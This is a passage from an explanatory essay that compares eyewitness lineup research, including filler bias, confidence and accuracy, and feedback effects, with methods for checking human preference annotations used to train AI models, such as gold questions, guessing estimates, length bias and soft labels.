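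These results also weaken Wixted and Mickes's defence of the Houston lineups, which relied on an overall average. Lineups that are unfair in opposite directions can look fair when averaged together. Across 60 Houston lineups, the share of mock witnesses who picked the suspect ranged from 2% to 92%, and in more than half of the lineups it was higher than chance would explain.

A lineup can pass the mock-witness test because the description is vague. Steblay and Wells found more bias when they gave mock witnesses detailed descriptions than brief ones. A suspect may also resemble the culprit in ways that no description mentions. Michael McAlister, who looked strikingly like the real attacker, spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault after police found him through a sketch made with the victim's help. Wixted and Wells advise that when police find a suspect through a sketch or a security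 image, the fillers should resemble that image too. The advice also applies when police find the suspect with face-recognition software, as in Detroit.

### Fillers that nobody would pick

Adding fillers who don't resemble the culprit to a lineup can make witnesses more confident in a wrong pick. In *The Dud Effect*, Charman, Wells and Joy (2011) showed students a film of a man planting a bomb, then a lineup without him. Some students saw two men who moderately resembled the bomber. Others saw the same two men and four "duds" who looked nothing like him. All the students had to pick someone, so every pick was wrong. Among the 108 students who picked one of the two lookalikes, average confidence was 6.6 out of 10 without the duds and 7.9 with them.

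In a second experiment, where 203 students could answer "not there", the duds raised the share who picked a lookalike from 32% to 50%. A third experiment, with a different crime, found no effect on how many people picked somebody, but the duds again raised confidence that the lookalikes were guilty. The effect on confidence is therefore better established than the effect on choosing.

The duds seem to work through their contrast with the lookalikes. Students who saw the duds rated both lookalikes as more similar to the bomber, including the one they hadn't picked. Even students who picked nobody gave higher ratings. Functional size can't detect this problem, because it depends only on whom mock witnesses pick, and nobody picks the duds.

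Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and Higham (2014), in *The dud-alternative effect in memory for associations*, also found the effect in multiple-choice memory tests, so it isn't limited to faces. By analogy, adding an absurd answer to a set as an attention check may make the other answers look better than they are. A designer could test this by having annotators rate the same two answers with and without the absurd one.

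### Separating recognition from guessing

If the suspect stands out, dividing the filler picks by five underestimates the risk to an innocent suspect. *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups* (Bell, Menne and Buchner, 2026) uses a model that allows for this. A multinomial model sets out the possible routes to each response, and researchers fit it by finding the probabilities that best reproduce how often people gave each response.

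When the culprit is in the lineup, the witness detects him with probability *dP* and picks him. A witness who doesn't detect him may still pick him because his photograph stands out, with probability *b*. Failing that, the witness guesses with probability *g*, and in a six-person lineup a sixth of the guesses fall on him. All other witnesses pick nobody. The probability of a correct pick is therefore

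*dP* + (1 − *dP*) × *b* + (1 − *dP*) × (1 − *b*) × *g* / 6

When the culprit is absent, the witness first has a chance, *dA*, of detecting his absence and rejecting the lineup. The later steps are the same.

Bell and colleagues showed 1,565 people one of two videos in which four football fans attack a supporter of a rival team. Each person then saw four lineups. In two, the suspect was an attacker from the video they had watched, and in the other two, he was an attacker from the video they had not watched. So the same men were guilty for some participants and innocent for others.

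The lineups without a culprit produced 1,261 filler picks. Dividing that by five gives an expected 252 picks of innocent suspects, but participants made 417. In the model, the excess comes from suspects who stood out, and the estimate of *b* is .06. The suspects may have stood out because the researchers took their photographs but got the fillers' photographs from a database.

The other estimates were .30 for detecting the culprit, .06 for detecting his absence and about .55 for guessing. With these values, the formula gives about 40 correct picks per 100 witnesses: 30 from detection, 4 because the culprit stood out and 6 from guessing. About a quarter of the correct picks therefore came from people who hadn't recognised him. Correct rejections were even weaker evidence of detection, because about 46% of witnesses rejected the lineups without a culprit but only an estimated 6% had detected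 that he was missing.

There is good evidence that the guessing estimate measures what it should. In earlier experiments, instructions implying that the culprit was probably in the lineup changed that estimate but not the others. But a "guess" in this model is any pick that comes neither from detection nor from a suspect who stands out, and the signal detection model would explain many of the same picks by a low criterion.

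### Gold questions

A gold question, whose answer the designer already knows, is the closest thing in annotation to a lineup filler. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to estimate guessing from errors on these questions. In the model, an annotator either judges a pair of answers carefully or flips a coin. If annotators always get gold questions right when they judge carefully, every error comes from a coin flip, and about as many flips should give the right answer by luck. An annotator who gets 12% of two-option gold questions wrong is therefore guessing on about 24% of them.

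With *k* options, the calculation is

share of guesses = error rate × *k* / (*k* − 1)

With six options, 12% errors would imply only about 14% guessing, because fewer guesses are right by luck.

The estimate is rough when there are few gold questions. Six errors in 50 is 12%, but the annotator's long-run error rate could plausibly be from 6% to 24%, which implies guessing on 11% to 48% of items. With 60 errors in 500, the range for guessing narrows to 19% to 30%.

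Some errors don't come from guessing. The annotators who checked emissions figures accepted 69% of the figures that broke a definition. If we assume that guessers accept half of the wrong figures and double that rate, we get 138% guessing, which is impossible. Many of the annotators must have misunderstood or overlooked the definitions.

The gold questions themselves can also mislead. In each row of this invented example, the annotator guesses on 24% of ordinary items.

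| Gold questions | Errors on gold questions | Estimated guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Like the other items, with correct answers | 12% | 24% |
| Easier, so the annotator guesses on only 4% of them | 2% | 4% |
| Half are recognisable, and the annotator takes care to get those right | 6% | 12% |
| 5% have the wrong answer on file | 16% | 32% |

### Choosing gold questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions should look like the rest of the work and have answers that are certain. They propose using a reward model to find these questions, by selecting the pairs of answers for which it predicts people's preference with the most confidence. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's predictions matched the recorded labels for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence.

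They then paid 90 people to choose the safer of two chatbot answers in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Half the annotators saw gold questions that looked like the others. The other half saw the same two with an added line telling them which answer to select. Anyone who got both gold questions right earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other items, both gold questions right | Accuracy on other items, at least one wrong |
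|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points compared with 7, but disguise may not explain the whole difference. One of the added lines told annotators to select an answer that explained how to hurt a former partner online, although the task was to choose the safer answer. An annotator who followed the main instructions would have failed that check.

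The two requirements also conflict. The pairs a reward model is most certain about are likely to be the easiest, so using them can underestimate guessing even if they look like ordinary items. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because the researchers also chose clear-cut pairs for the other seven items. A reward model can also be certain and wrong, in which case annotators who answered correctly would lose their bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts check the model's selection. Those experts could also add some difficult items whose answers they can establish independently.

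For many pairs of responses, even experts can't be certain of the right answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 of an annotator's labels to judge reliably whether the annotator was careful. They propose showing annotators some pairs twice instead. Someone guessing at random will contradict their first answer half the time, so a 12% reversal rate would imply that about 24% of answers were guesses. This estimate would be too high if some annotators changed their minds, and too low if some remembered their first answers and repeated them.

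### Paying by gold questions

A company can pay a bonus to annotators who reach a pass mark on the gold questions, or pay a little for each correct answer. Both papers analyse how annotators would respond if they chose their effort based on the payment rule. With a pass mark, adding gold questions measures effort more accurately, but it also lets careful annotators reduce their effort until they are just good enough to pass. Extra questions therefore help less than you would expect from ordinary statistics.

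The papers compare each scheme with an ideal in which the company can observe effort directly. With *n* gold questions, the company's loss relative to this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under a pass mark, and to 1/*n* when pay rises with each correct answer. Going from 25 questions to 100 would cut the loss by roughly 58% under the first scheme and 75% under the second. The proofs assume that annotators dislike risk and find each further increase in effort more burdensome than the last. Liu, Cai and colleagues still see an advantage in the pass mark because it gives the company firmer control over how much effort annotators put in.

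There is little evidence that such payments improve real annotators' work. Everyone in the experiment with 90 people could earn the bonus, so that experiment can't show what effect the bonus had. The bonus in the emissions experiment had no meaningful effect.

### Predicting the label without the question

An annotator who always picks the longer answer never contradicts himself, and passes every gold question on which the longer answer is right. A version of the mock-witness test, in which someone with no memory of the crime views the lineup, might catch such habits. In annotation, a person or program would see two answers without the question, or only their lengths, and try to predict which one the annotator chose.

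Researchers ran tests of this kind on language data before chatbots were common. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues studied collections in which workers had read a sentence and written three more: one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. A simple program given only the new sentence classified it correctly 67% of the time in one collection and 53% in another, compared with about 33% for guessing. Words such as "nobody" were signs that a sentence was a contradiction.

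For preference data, Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported a related result in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained models with a reward that depended only on answer length, and reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. Both results are now old, and a designer can't use them to judge how strong such cues are in new labels. But counting words is easy, so a designer can repeat the length test on every batch.

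Successful predictions need more careful interpretation here than in a lineup. Mock witnesses shouldn't be able to find the suspect, but a reader who never sees the question may rightly reject an answer that is rude or contradicts itself. Longer answers may also be more complete. To test whether length itself sways annotators, a designer could choose gold questions so that the longer answer is right in half of them and the shorter in the rest.

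Suppose annotators make errors on 6% of the items where the longer answer is right and 18% of the items where the shorter one is, with equal numbers of each. The average is still 12%, and doubling it gives 24%. But coin flips alone would produce the same error rate in both groups. The multinomial model, adapted here by analogy, explains the difference. Annotators fail to detect the better answer on 24% of items. They choose the longer answer because of its length on half of these (12% of all items) and flip a coin on the rest. The coin flips cause a 6% error rate in both groups, and the preference for length adds 12 percentage points when the shorter answer is right.

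## When does confidence predict accuracy?

Gold questions show roughly how often an annotator guesses, but not which ordinary labels were guesses. One way to identify the guesses is to ask annotators how sure they are. For decades, eyewitness researchers told courts that a witness's confidence revealed very little about accuracy. Many now think it can be highly informative if the police ask at the right moment.

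### How a weak correlation misled the courts

From the 1970s, psychologists staged crimes, asked witnesses to identify the culprit and say how confident they were, and calculated the correlation between confidence and accuracy. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. According to Wixted and Wells, the early results mostly fell between 0 and .20. As late as 2014, the American Psychological Association told a court that average correlations lay "between little more than 0 and .29". Judges had already acted on such figures. In 2005, Georgia's supreme court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty, and Utah's did the same in 2012.

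In 1995 Siegfried Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 experiments and analyzed the witnesses who picked someone separately from those who picked nobody. Among those who picked someone, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged .41. A year later, Peter Juslin and colleagues showed that this correlation can be low even when confidence matches accuracy exactly, so that people who are 60% sure are right 60% of the time, and those who are 80% sure, 80% of the time. *Child Witness Expressions of Certainty Are Informative* explains that the correlation also depends on how people are distributed across the levels of confidence.

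Here are two invented groups of 100 witnesses. In both, 70 witnesses are right and confidence matches accuracy exactly.

| Stated confidence | Correct in group A | Correct in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 of 10 | 20 of 50 |
| 70% | 56 of 80 | – |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 |
| Correlation | .29 | .65 |

When confidence matches accuracy in this way, the correlation is

standard deviation of stated confidence / √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

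where *p* is the share of witnesses who are right. The bottom of the fraction is .46 for both groups. The top is .13 for group A, where most people say 70%, and .30 for group B, where everyone chooses one extreme or the other. But a witness who is 100% confident is equally trustworthy in both groups, and a court needs to know about that witness, not about the spread of the others.

Wixted and Wells obtained the original data from three of Sporer's 30 experiments, in which the correlation averaged only .37. For witnesses who had picked a suspect, they calculated the percentage who were right at each level of confidence. On average, 61% were right at the lowest level and 97% at the highest. In later experiments they analysed the same way, accuracy at the highest level was mostly between 95% and 100%.

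Wixted and Wells conclude that confidence predicts accuracy when five conditions are met: the lineup has only one suspect, he doesn't stand out, the witness is told that the culprit may be absent, the officer doesn't know who the suspect is, and the witness states their confidence immediately. Later statements don't count, because feedback can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Jennifer Thompson hesitated for almost five minutes before she said of Ronald Cotton's photograph, "I think this is the guy." By the trial she was certain. Wixted and Wells argue that a hesitant first pick is a warning of error however good or bad the procedure was, and that the legal system went wrong in Cotton's case by ignoring that warning.

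### Which errors count?

The measure that Wixted and Wells used is suspect identification accuracy, the share of suspect picks that fall on guilty suspects:

guilty suspects picked / (guilty suspects picked + innocent suspects picked)

Wixted and Mickes calculated it for the large laboratory study by Ayala and colleagues. These results are for simultaneous lineups, 1,390 with the culprit and 1,383 without.

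| Confidence, out of 100 | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked (estimate) | Suspect identification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (90–100) | 414 | 9 | 98% |
| Medium (70–80) | 219 | 20 | 92% |
| Low (0–60) | 262 | 65 | 80% |

The target-absent lineups had no designated suspect, so the figures for innocent suspects are one-sixth of all picks from those lineups. Witnesses made 52 of those picks with high confidence. If an innocent suspect had stood out enough to attract half of those 52, high-confidence accuracy would have been 94%.

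Suspect identification accuracy ignores filler picks, because the police don't charge fillers. If we count those picks as mistakes too, 414 of the 483 high-confidence picks were right, or 86%. A 2006 experiment by Neil Brewer and Gary Wells counted errors in much the same way and found that the most confident witnesses were right 85% of the time. Some psychologists concluded that witnesses were overconfident. Both ways of counting are correct, but a court already knows that the witness picked the suspect, so it needs suspect identification accuracy, which is higher.

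The lower figure is the better comparison for annotators, whose mistakes go unnoticed outside the gold questions. Even if annotators judged their own accuracy as well as these witnesses did, a developer shouldn't expect 98% of their confident labels to be right.

### Why police need evidence before a lineup

The percentages in the table also assume that half of all suspects are guilty. This share is called the base rate, and it affects how much a pick proves:

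odds of guilt after the pick = odds before × (rate of picking guilty suspects / rate of picking innocent suspects)

Witnesses picked about 30% of the guilty suspects and 0.65% of the innocent ones with high confidence, so a high-confidence pick multiplies the odds of guilt by about 46. The multiplier is 11 at medium confidence and 4 at low confidence. If the base rate of guilty suspects is 35%, the estimate for Houston, the odds of guilt are 35 to 65 before a pick and about 25 to 1, or 96%, after a high-confidence pick. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

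| Share of suspects who are guilty | Accuracy at high confidence | At medium confidence | At low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 92% | 80% |
| 35% | 96% | 85% | 68% |
| 10% | 84% | 55% | 31% |

Under the official recommendations, police should write down their evidence against a suspect before putting him in a lineup, because lineups based on hunches lower the base rate, the share of suspects who are guilty. A larger share of the suspects witnesses pick are then innocent, even though the witnesses' memories are no worse. When only one suspect in ten is guilty, a suspect picked with high confidence still has a 16% chance of being innocent, and most low-confidence picks are wrong.

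The Houston figure is a model's estimate. Wixted and Mickes tested the model on laboratory data mixed so that 35% of the lineups contained the culprit. The model estimated 32% for simultaneous lineups and 37% for sequential ones. However, *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* reports that the model overestimates the share of guilty suspects when that share is low, which makes suspect picks appear more accurate than they are. The model is therefore least reliable for police forces that run lineups on weak evidence, where an accurate estimate matters most.

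### How often are the conditions met?

Loftus and Greenspan (2017), in *If I'm Certain, Is It True?*, used a late-2011 survey of 619 American police agencies to examine how often real lineups satisfy Wixted and Wells's conditions. About 84% of the agencies warned witnesses that the culprit might be absent, and 69% allowed only one suspect per lineup. But only about 31% of photo lineups were double-blind. Agencies recorded confidence for 76% of identifications and for 44% of cases where the witness picked nobody. Practice has changed since then, but many lineups will still meet only some of the five conditions. Loftus and Greenspan point out that nobody has established how to treat a lineup that meets two or three of them.

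*Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message* (Mickes, Clark and Gronlund, 2017), a reply to Wixted and Wells, argued that confidence is still useful when the conditions aren't met. Accuracy rises with confidence in unfair lineups too, though it reaches a lower maximum. In one experiment, suspect identification accuracy was 93% whether or not witnesses were told that the culprit might be absent. In another, an administrator steered witnesses towards the suspect, and those who picked an innocent suspect became less confident, so their lower confidence was a sign of the error.

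That last result conflicts with Charman and Quiroz's experiment, in which witnesses were more confident in their false picks when the administrator knew who the suspect was. So a judge can't assume that a steered witness will hesitate. Mickes and colleagues are right that jurors shouldn't ignore confidence just because the police broke a rule. But the 95–100% figure comes from sound procedures, so jurors shouldn't apply it to a lineup in which the suspect stood out.

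In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) dispute some researchers' claim that nearly all the mistaken witnesses in the DNA exoneration cases had been unsure at first. If that were true, confident first picks would seldom convict innocent people. Brandon Garrett, who collected the records, found trial transcripts for 161 of the cases. In 21% of them, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. In 40%, they had first picked somebody else or nobody, and in 9% they said they had never seen the attacker's face. Some cases had more than one of these problems. In the 43% with none, the transcripts don't show whether the first pick was confident. Police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases.

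A witness's memory can also change before the police run any lineup. Berkowitz and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who is punched by a customer and then sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a similar assault. The clerk decides that the man in the photograph is his attacker, and later picks him from a lineup with high confidence. Even if the lineup is fair and double-blind, it isn't the first test of the clerk's memory. Berkowitz and colleagues examined 703 exonerations involving mistaken witnesses and found that 46% of the innocent people had become suspects because of an eyewitness's memory. In some cases, the victim had noticed the person in the street.

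### Confident witnesses who saw very little

Wixted and Wells expected highly confident witnesses to be accurate even after a poor view of the culprit. In theory, people know when they have seen little and demand a stronger match before they claim to be certain. A poor view should therefore produce fewer confident picks without making those picks much less accurate.

Ayala and colleagues' study, which simulated distances from 10 to 210 feet, fits this theory fairly well. At 10 feet, 33% of participants picked a suspect with high confidence, compared with less than 3% at 210 feet. The accuracy of these picks stayed very high at most distances and was still 89% at 210 feet.

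Other experiments have found lower accuracy at high confidence. When Robert Lockamyeir and colleagues simulated a distance of 20 metres, participants could barely distinguish the culprit from other people, and only 63% of their high-confidence suspect picks were right. Berkowitz and colleagues report that people who are poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (2025), Moore, Zwemer and colleagues showed a theft to 1,055 children and adults through virtual-reality headsets, with a viewing time of 6 or 34 seconds. High confidence did not predict high accuracy with either viewing time. But participants remembered the culprits poorly even after the longer view, and too few adults were highly confident for the researchers to plot their accuracy.

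Wixted and Mickes reply that these failures are based on very few picks. Lockamyeir's figure of 63% comes from about 19 picks among 1,194 participants, so a few careless people could have lowered it, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Confident picks after a poor view are rare, but that doesn't make them safer to rely on. A court that hears from such a witness needs to know how often people in the same position are right. For witnesses who saw almost nothing, the available experiments don't justify assuming that confident picks are 95% accurate.

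Researchers disagreed about the Houston witnesses because they counted different errors. Among highly confident witnesses who picked someone, Giacona and colleagues found that 87% of those with a good view had picked the suspect, compared with 71% of those with a poor view. They concluded that a poor view makes even confident witnesses less accurate. Wixted and Mickes put together two groups from the laboratory study with similar figures, 88% and 73%. Because they knew who was guilty in the laboratory study, they could also check the suspect identifications, and found that 98% were correct in the first group and 96% in the second. Poor views had led to many more errors, but most of the extra errors were identifications of fillers. In annotation, such errors would remain in the training data.

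### Is speed a better guide?

Witnesses who pick quickly also tend to be right more often than those who pick slowly. A common explanation is that a witness with a strong memory soon has enough evidence to pick one face, while a witness with a weak memory keeps comparing several.

*Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* (Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues, 2025) compared how well confidence and response speed predict accuracy, using a pilot and three further experiments. In the pilot, 52 students each studied 40 faces for one or five seconds and, after a minute of word puzzles, decided whether a new photograph showed the same person. Later experiments added lineups and blurred or grainy images. Among people who picked a suspect, accuracy differed by 24 to 34 percentage points between the best and worst confidence levels, but by 3 to 15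 points between the best and worst speeds. With blurred and grainy images included, the difference in accuracy between fast and slow picks was too small to distinguish from chance.

Confidence was less informative when people rejected the faces, with differences of 7 to 21 points, and speed was almost uninformative. The response time that best separates right picks from wrong ones also varies. In an earlier experiment by Brewer and colleagues, it was 13 seconds when the test came immediately and 36 seconds after a 15-minute delay.

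Annotation software can record response times at no extra cost, but fast labels need more careful interpretation than fast picks from a lineup. A witness can take in a face at a glance, but an annotator who chooses between two long answers after four seconds probably hasn't read them. A designer could compare each response time with the time needed to read the text, then use gold questions to check whether fast or slow readers make more mistakes. The research on witnesses is a reason to run this test, but we can't use it to predict the result.

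### One suspect, live

According to Wixted and Mickes, highly confident identifications were right only about 80% of the time in earlier research on showups, where the witness sees only the suspect. Most of those experiments used photographs, although the police usually show the suspect in person.

In *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026) tested live showups with 229 visitors to a science festival in Bristol. Each visitor watched an actor for ten seconds from 12 feet away. Five minutes later, the visitor saw either the same actor or a different one of the same sex and ethnic group. All 72 people who said it was "definitely" the same person were right, compared with about 80% of those who said "probably". Of the 92 people certain it was someone else, 92% were right. Faster identifications also tended to be more accurate.

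The visitors had a clear view and a short wait, and nothing suggested that the actor was guilty. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, the suspect stood next to a police officer with his hands placed as if in handcuffs, and witnesses made half of their false identifications with high confidence. In laboratory showups without those cues, the share was 27%.

Mickes and colleagues also examined 153 real showups in Denver and Hartford. Two retired prosecutors rated the strength of the other evidence, which the researchers used as a substitute for knowing who was guilty. By this measure, more confident witnesses were again more accurate. The result is encouraging but indirect, because the evidence against an innocent person can be strong, and police may look harder for evidence after a confident identification.

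### What does "slightly better" mean?

Developers often ask annotators how strongly they prefer an answer, and sometimes treat the reply as a measure of confidence, which is different. An annotator may be certain that one answer is slightly better because the other has a misplaced comma. If the answers give different doses of a drug, the annotator may know that one is much worse without being sure which. Meta's scale for Llama 2, which Hugo Touvron and colleagues described in 2023, ran from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or "unsure", so annotators chose the same lowest level whether they saw a tiny difference or were unsure.

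Pavlovic and colleagues offered their annotators an "unsure" option instead of a numerical rating, because research shows that people are poor at expressing their uncertainty as numbers. They cite evidence that people show little general overconfidence on questions with two options, but are very overconfident when asked for a range that they think contains the right answer. For preference labels, a designer could ask how much better the chosen answer is and, separately, whether the annotator is sure, because these are different questions. An experiment would have to show whether annotators treat them as different.

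### Margins, weights and soft labels

Developers can use ratings of preference strength or confidence in training in three main ways. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, answer A scored 1.1 points higher than answer B, which gave A a 75% chance of being preferred, and a label favoring A pushed the scores apart with a force of 0.25.

A margin is a number that training subtracts from A's lead before calculating this push. With a margin of 3, a lead of 1.1 counts as −1.9, so training keeps pushing hard until A's lead is well above 3. A weight multiplies the push, so a strong preference might count three times as much as a slight one. A soft label replaces the plain verdict "A" with a target probability, such as 60% or 95%, and the push is the target minus the model's prediction.

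| Use of the rating | Push from a slight preference for A | Push from a strong preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Soft label of 60% or 95% | −0.15 | 0.20 |

Only the soft label can reduce A's lead after an annotator has chosen A. That reduction makes sense if the annotator's slight preference deserves 60% confidence and the model already gives A 75%. Margins and weights always push A further ahead, which is a problem if many slight preferences are guesses.

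Meta used margins for Llama 2 and found that they helped a little, mainly on pairs with a clear winner. It dropped them for Llama 3 in 2024 because the benefit shrank as the data grew. NVIDIA used weights in *HelpSteer2-Preference* the same year.

Llama 2's results also show that strong preferences were easier than weak ones to predict from other annotators' choices. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on about 81% of pairs where they had rated one response "significantly better", and on 55% of pairs in the lowest category of preference strength, barely above chance. These figures measure agreement, so the same pattern would appear if annotators shared a strong but mistaken liking for long answers.

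### When there is a right answer

A designer can test confidence as eyewitness researchers now do, by calculating accuracy at each confidence level on gold questions, which have known answers. Suppose annotators are right on 60% of the gold questions where they call an answer slightly better and on 95% of those where they call it much better. These percentages could then serve as soft labels for similar items. The method extends the research on witnesses and needs many gold questions at each level. If those questions are easier than the ordinary items, the percentages will be too high. Annotators should also state their confidence before they see a pre-label, because in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment suggestions raised confidence with no evidence that they improved accuracy.

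The base rate also affects how often confident annotators are right. When an annotator chooses between two answers in random order, each side has the better answer half the time. But when annotators search for a rare fault, such as a dangerous instruction in one answer out of 100, even confident reports will often be wrong. If a confident report multiplied the odds by 46, as a confident pick did in the laboratory lineups, only about 32% of such reports would be correct. A second person should check these reports before the developer trains on them. Like the police, the developer could also raise the base rate by using other evidence, such as an automatic filter, to choose which answers people examine.

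Pavlovic and colleagues' experiment shows how easily researchers can mistake the benefit of better labels for a benefit of recording uncertainty. When several people relabel an image, their most popular answer may differ from the original label, and a classifier may improve only because the new label is right. For ordinary handwritten digits on which people disagreed, the strongest classifier scored 70% against the original labels when trained on the most popular new answers, and 74–75% when trained on the full spread of answers. The most popular answer was the same in both sets of training labels, so the improvement came from the added information about uncertainty.

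Answers on the deliberately ambiguous digits are harder to score. A program blended two digits to make each image and an older model labelled it, but people's most common answer differed from that label for about a third of the images. If most people see a 4 and the model labelled the image a 9, we can't say whether a confident "4" is correct until we decide whether the majority's answer or the model's label counts as the right one.

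### When the question is one of taste

A person's confidence in preferring one poem to another can't predict whether the choice is correct, because there is no correct choice. It may still predict whether other people would choose the same poem. A developer can also measure this agreement directly by asking many people and counting how many choose each poem.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to predict this division. Instead of declaring B better, the judge estimates the share of people who would prefer B. In one version of the training, the judge gives a probability *p*, sees a single vote, and receives the reward

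1 − (*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 if the voter chose A. Suppose 80% of people prefer B. A judge that always answers 100% earns 0.80 on average, and one that answers 50% earns 0.75. The best answer is the true share, 80%, which earns 0.84. The judge can therefore learn how divided people are from single votes, without anyone stating how confident they are.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of using 50,000 votes to train a judge. One judge learned from single votes on 50,000 pairs and the other from ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs. Before training, the judge's estimates of how votes divided had a root-mean-square error of about 35 percentage points. Training on ten votes per pair reduced the error to 31 points, and training on single votes reduced it to 28. Rescaling alone, applied to the untrained judge's probabilities, reduced it to 29. The researchers recommend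 collecting single votes on more pairs, but they also used different training methods for the two judges, so the number of votes per pair may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers generated all these votes by asking another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer as various invented people. The judge trained on single votes agreed with the majority of these simulated voters on 87% of pairs, and a judge trained by the researchers' method agreed with human annotators on 73% of pairs in a separate collection. It was right on about 47% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a test in which one answer is objectively correct. The tests differ in difficulty, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they show that a judge trained to predict agreement can do so well and still judge correctness poorly.

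Weighting votes by strength of preference also affects whose taste the model learns. Suppose one annotator strongly prefers poem A and two slightly prefer poem B. If each vote counts equally, the reward model learns that A has a 33% chance of being preferred. If the strong preference has a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, the figure is 60%, and training favours the poem that most annotators liked less. A developer might want this, for instance to avoid answers that a few people would hate. But the developer is then deciding whom the model should please, and can't justify the weights by claiming that confident annotators are more often right.

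## How do feedback, discussion and repetition change a judgment?

Jennifer Thompson was hesitant when she picked Ronald Cotton's photograph but certain at his trial. The jury never learned how unsure she had been, according to The Marshall Project's *Eyewitness Testimony Is Unreliable or Is It* (2015).

According to Frontline's *What Jennifer Saw* (1997), a television documentary, officers told Thompson after she picked the photograph, "We thought this might be the one." She later saw seven men in a live lineup, and Cotton was the only one whose photograph she had also seen. She said it was between numbers 4 and 5, asked both to repeat their movements, and settled on number 5, Cotton. The police then told her he was the man she had picked from the photographs. Another woman had been raped the same night as Thompson, and the police believed the same man had done it. She picked number 4, an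 innocent stand-in, but the jury at the first trial never heard about her.

In *Jennifer Thompson*, an interview for Frontline's documentary, Thompson remembered being "sure when I looked at the photo". At a second trial in 1987, Cotton's lawyer brought the real attacker, Bobby Poole, into the courtroom. Thompson looked at him and didn't recognise him.

Between the photographs and the first trial, Thompson received the officers' approval and saw Cotton again. One case can't show how much each contributed to her certainty, but researchers have studied the two separately.

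### What praise does to a memory

In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed 352 people security footage of a gunman entering a shop, followed by five photographs that didn't include him. Everyone wrongly picked one of the five. The experimenter told some of them, "Good. You identified the actual suspect," and told others nothing. According to *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2022), people who had heard the praise remembered being more certain when they chose, having a better view of the gunman and paying more attention to his face. They were also more willing to testify.

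Steblay, Wells and Douglass (2014), in *The Eyewitness Post-Identification Feedback Effect 15 Years Later*, pooled experiments with about 7,000 participants. Praise of this kind raised witnesses' remembered certainty by 0.98 standard deviations, which puts the average witness who heard it above about 84% of those who didn't. *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, a set of slides on the same research, reports that praise also raised witnesses' ratings of their view by 0.58 standard deviations and of their attention by 0.48. Certainty, view and attention are three of the five factors in the Supreme Court's *Manson* test, so an officer who says "good" can make a mistaken witness look more reliable on all three.

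The effect is weaker for witnesses who picked the right person. Psychologists think this is because those witnesses can remember recognising a face, while witnesses who guessed have no such memory and use the praise to judge how good their view was. Feedback therefore makes confidence less useful as evidence, because it raises confidence most among witnesses who are wrong. In *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (Smalarz, 2015), 6% of mistaken witnesses claimed at least 80% confidence without feedback, compared with 29% of those who received it.

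The experiment by Bell and colleagues on the attack by football fans gives figures for both kinds of witness. After each lineup, the researchers chose at random whether to tell participants that most people had given the same answer or that most had answered differently. They then asked participants how confident they were, from 0 to 100%. The table counts picks made with more than 70% confidence and treats filler picks as errors.

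| Message before the confidence question | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident picks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people gave a different answer | 242 | 152 | 61% |
| Most people gave the same answer | 375 | 497 | 43% |

After either message, 32% of picks were right, as expected, since people had already chosen. But after the favourable message there were about 50% more confident correct picks, and more than three times as many confident errors, than after the other message. Every participant received both messages and nobody answered without one, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the favourable message raising confidence and how much from the other lowering it.

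Feedback given to a witness can also mislead the people who judge the testimony. In a 2014 experiment that Smalarz describes, she and Wells filmed witnesses testifying and asked viewers whether they believed them. When the witnesses had received no feedback, viewers believed 70% of the accurate ones and 36% of the mistaken ones. When the witnesses had been praised, viewers believed about 63% of both the accurate and the mistaken ones.

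### Does it help to ask first?

If witnesses form their confidence only when someone asks about it, asking before they get feedback should protect their answers from its influence. In a 1999 experiment, Wells and Bradfield had people think privately for three minutes about their certainty, view and attention before hearing the praise, and this removed most of its effect. But in 2009, Quinlivan and colleagues found that asking about certainty first only partly protected witnesses, and the effect of the praise returned after a week.

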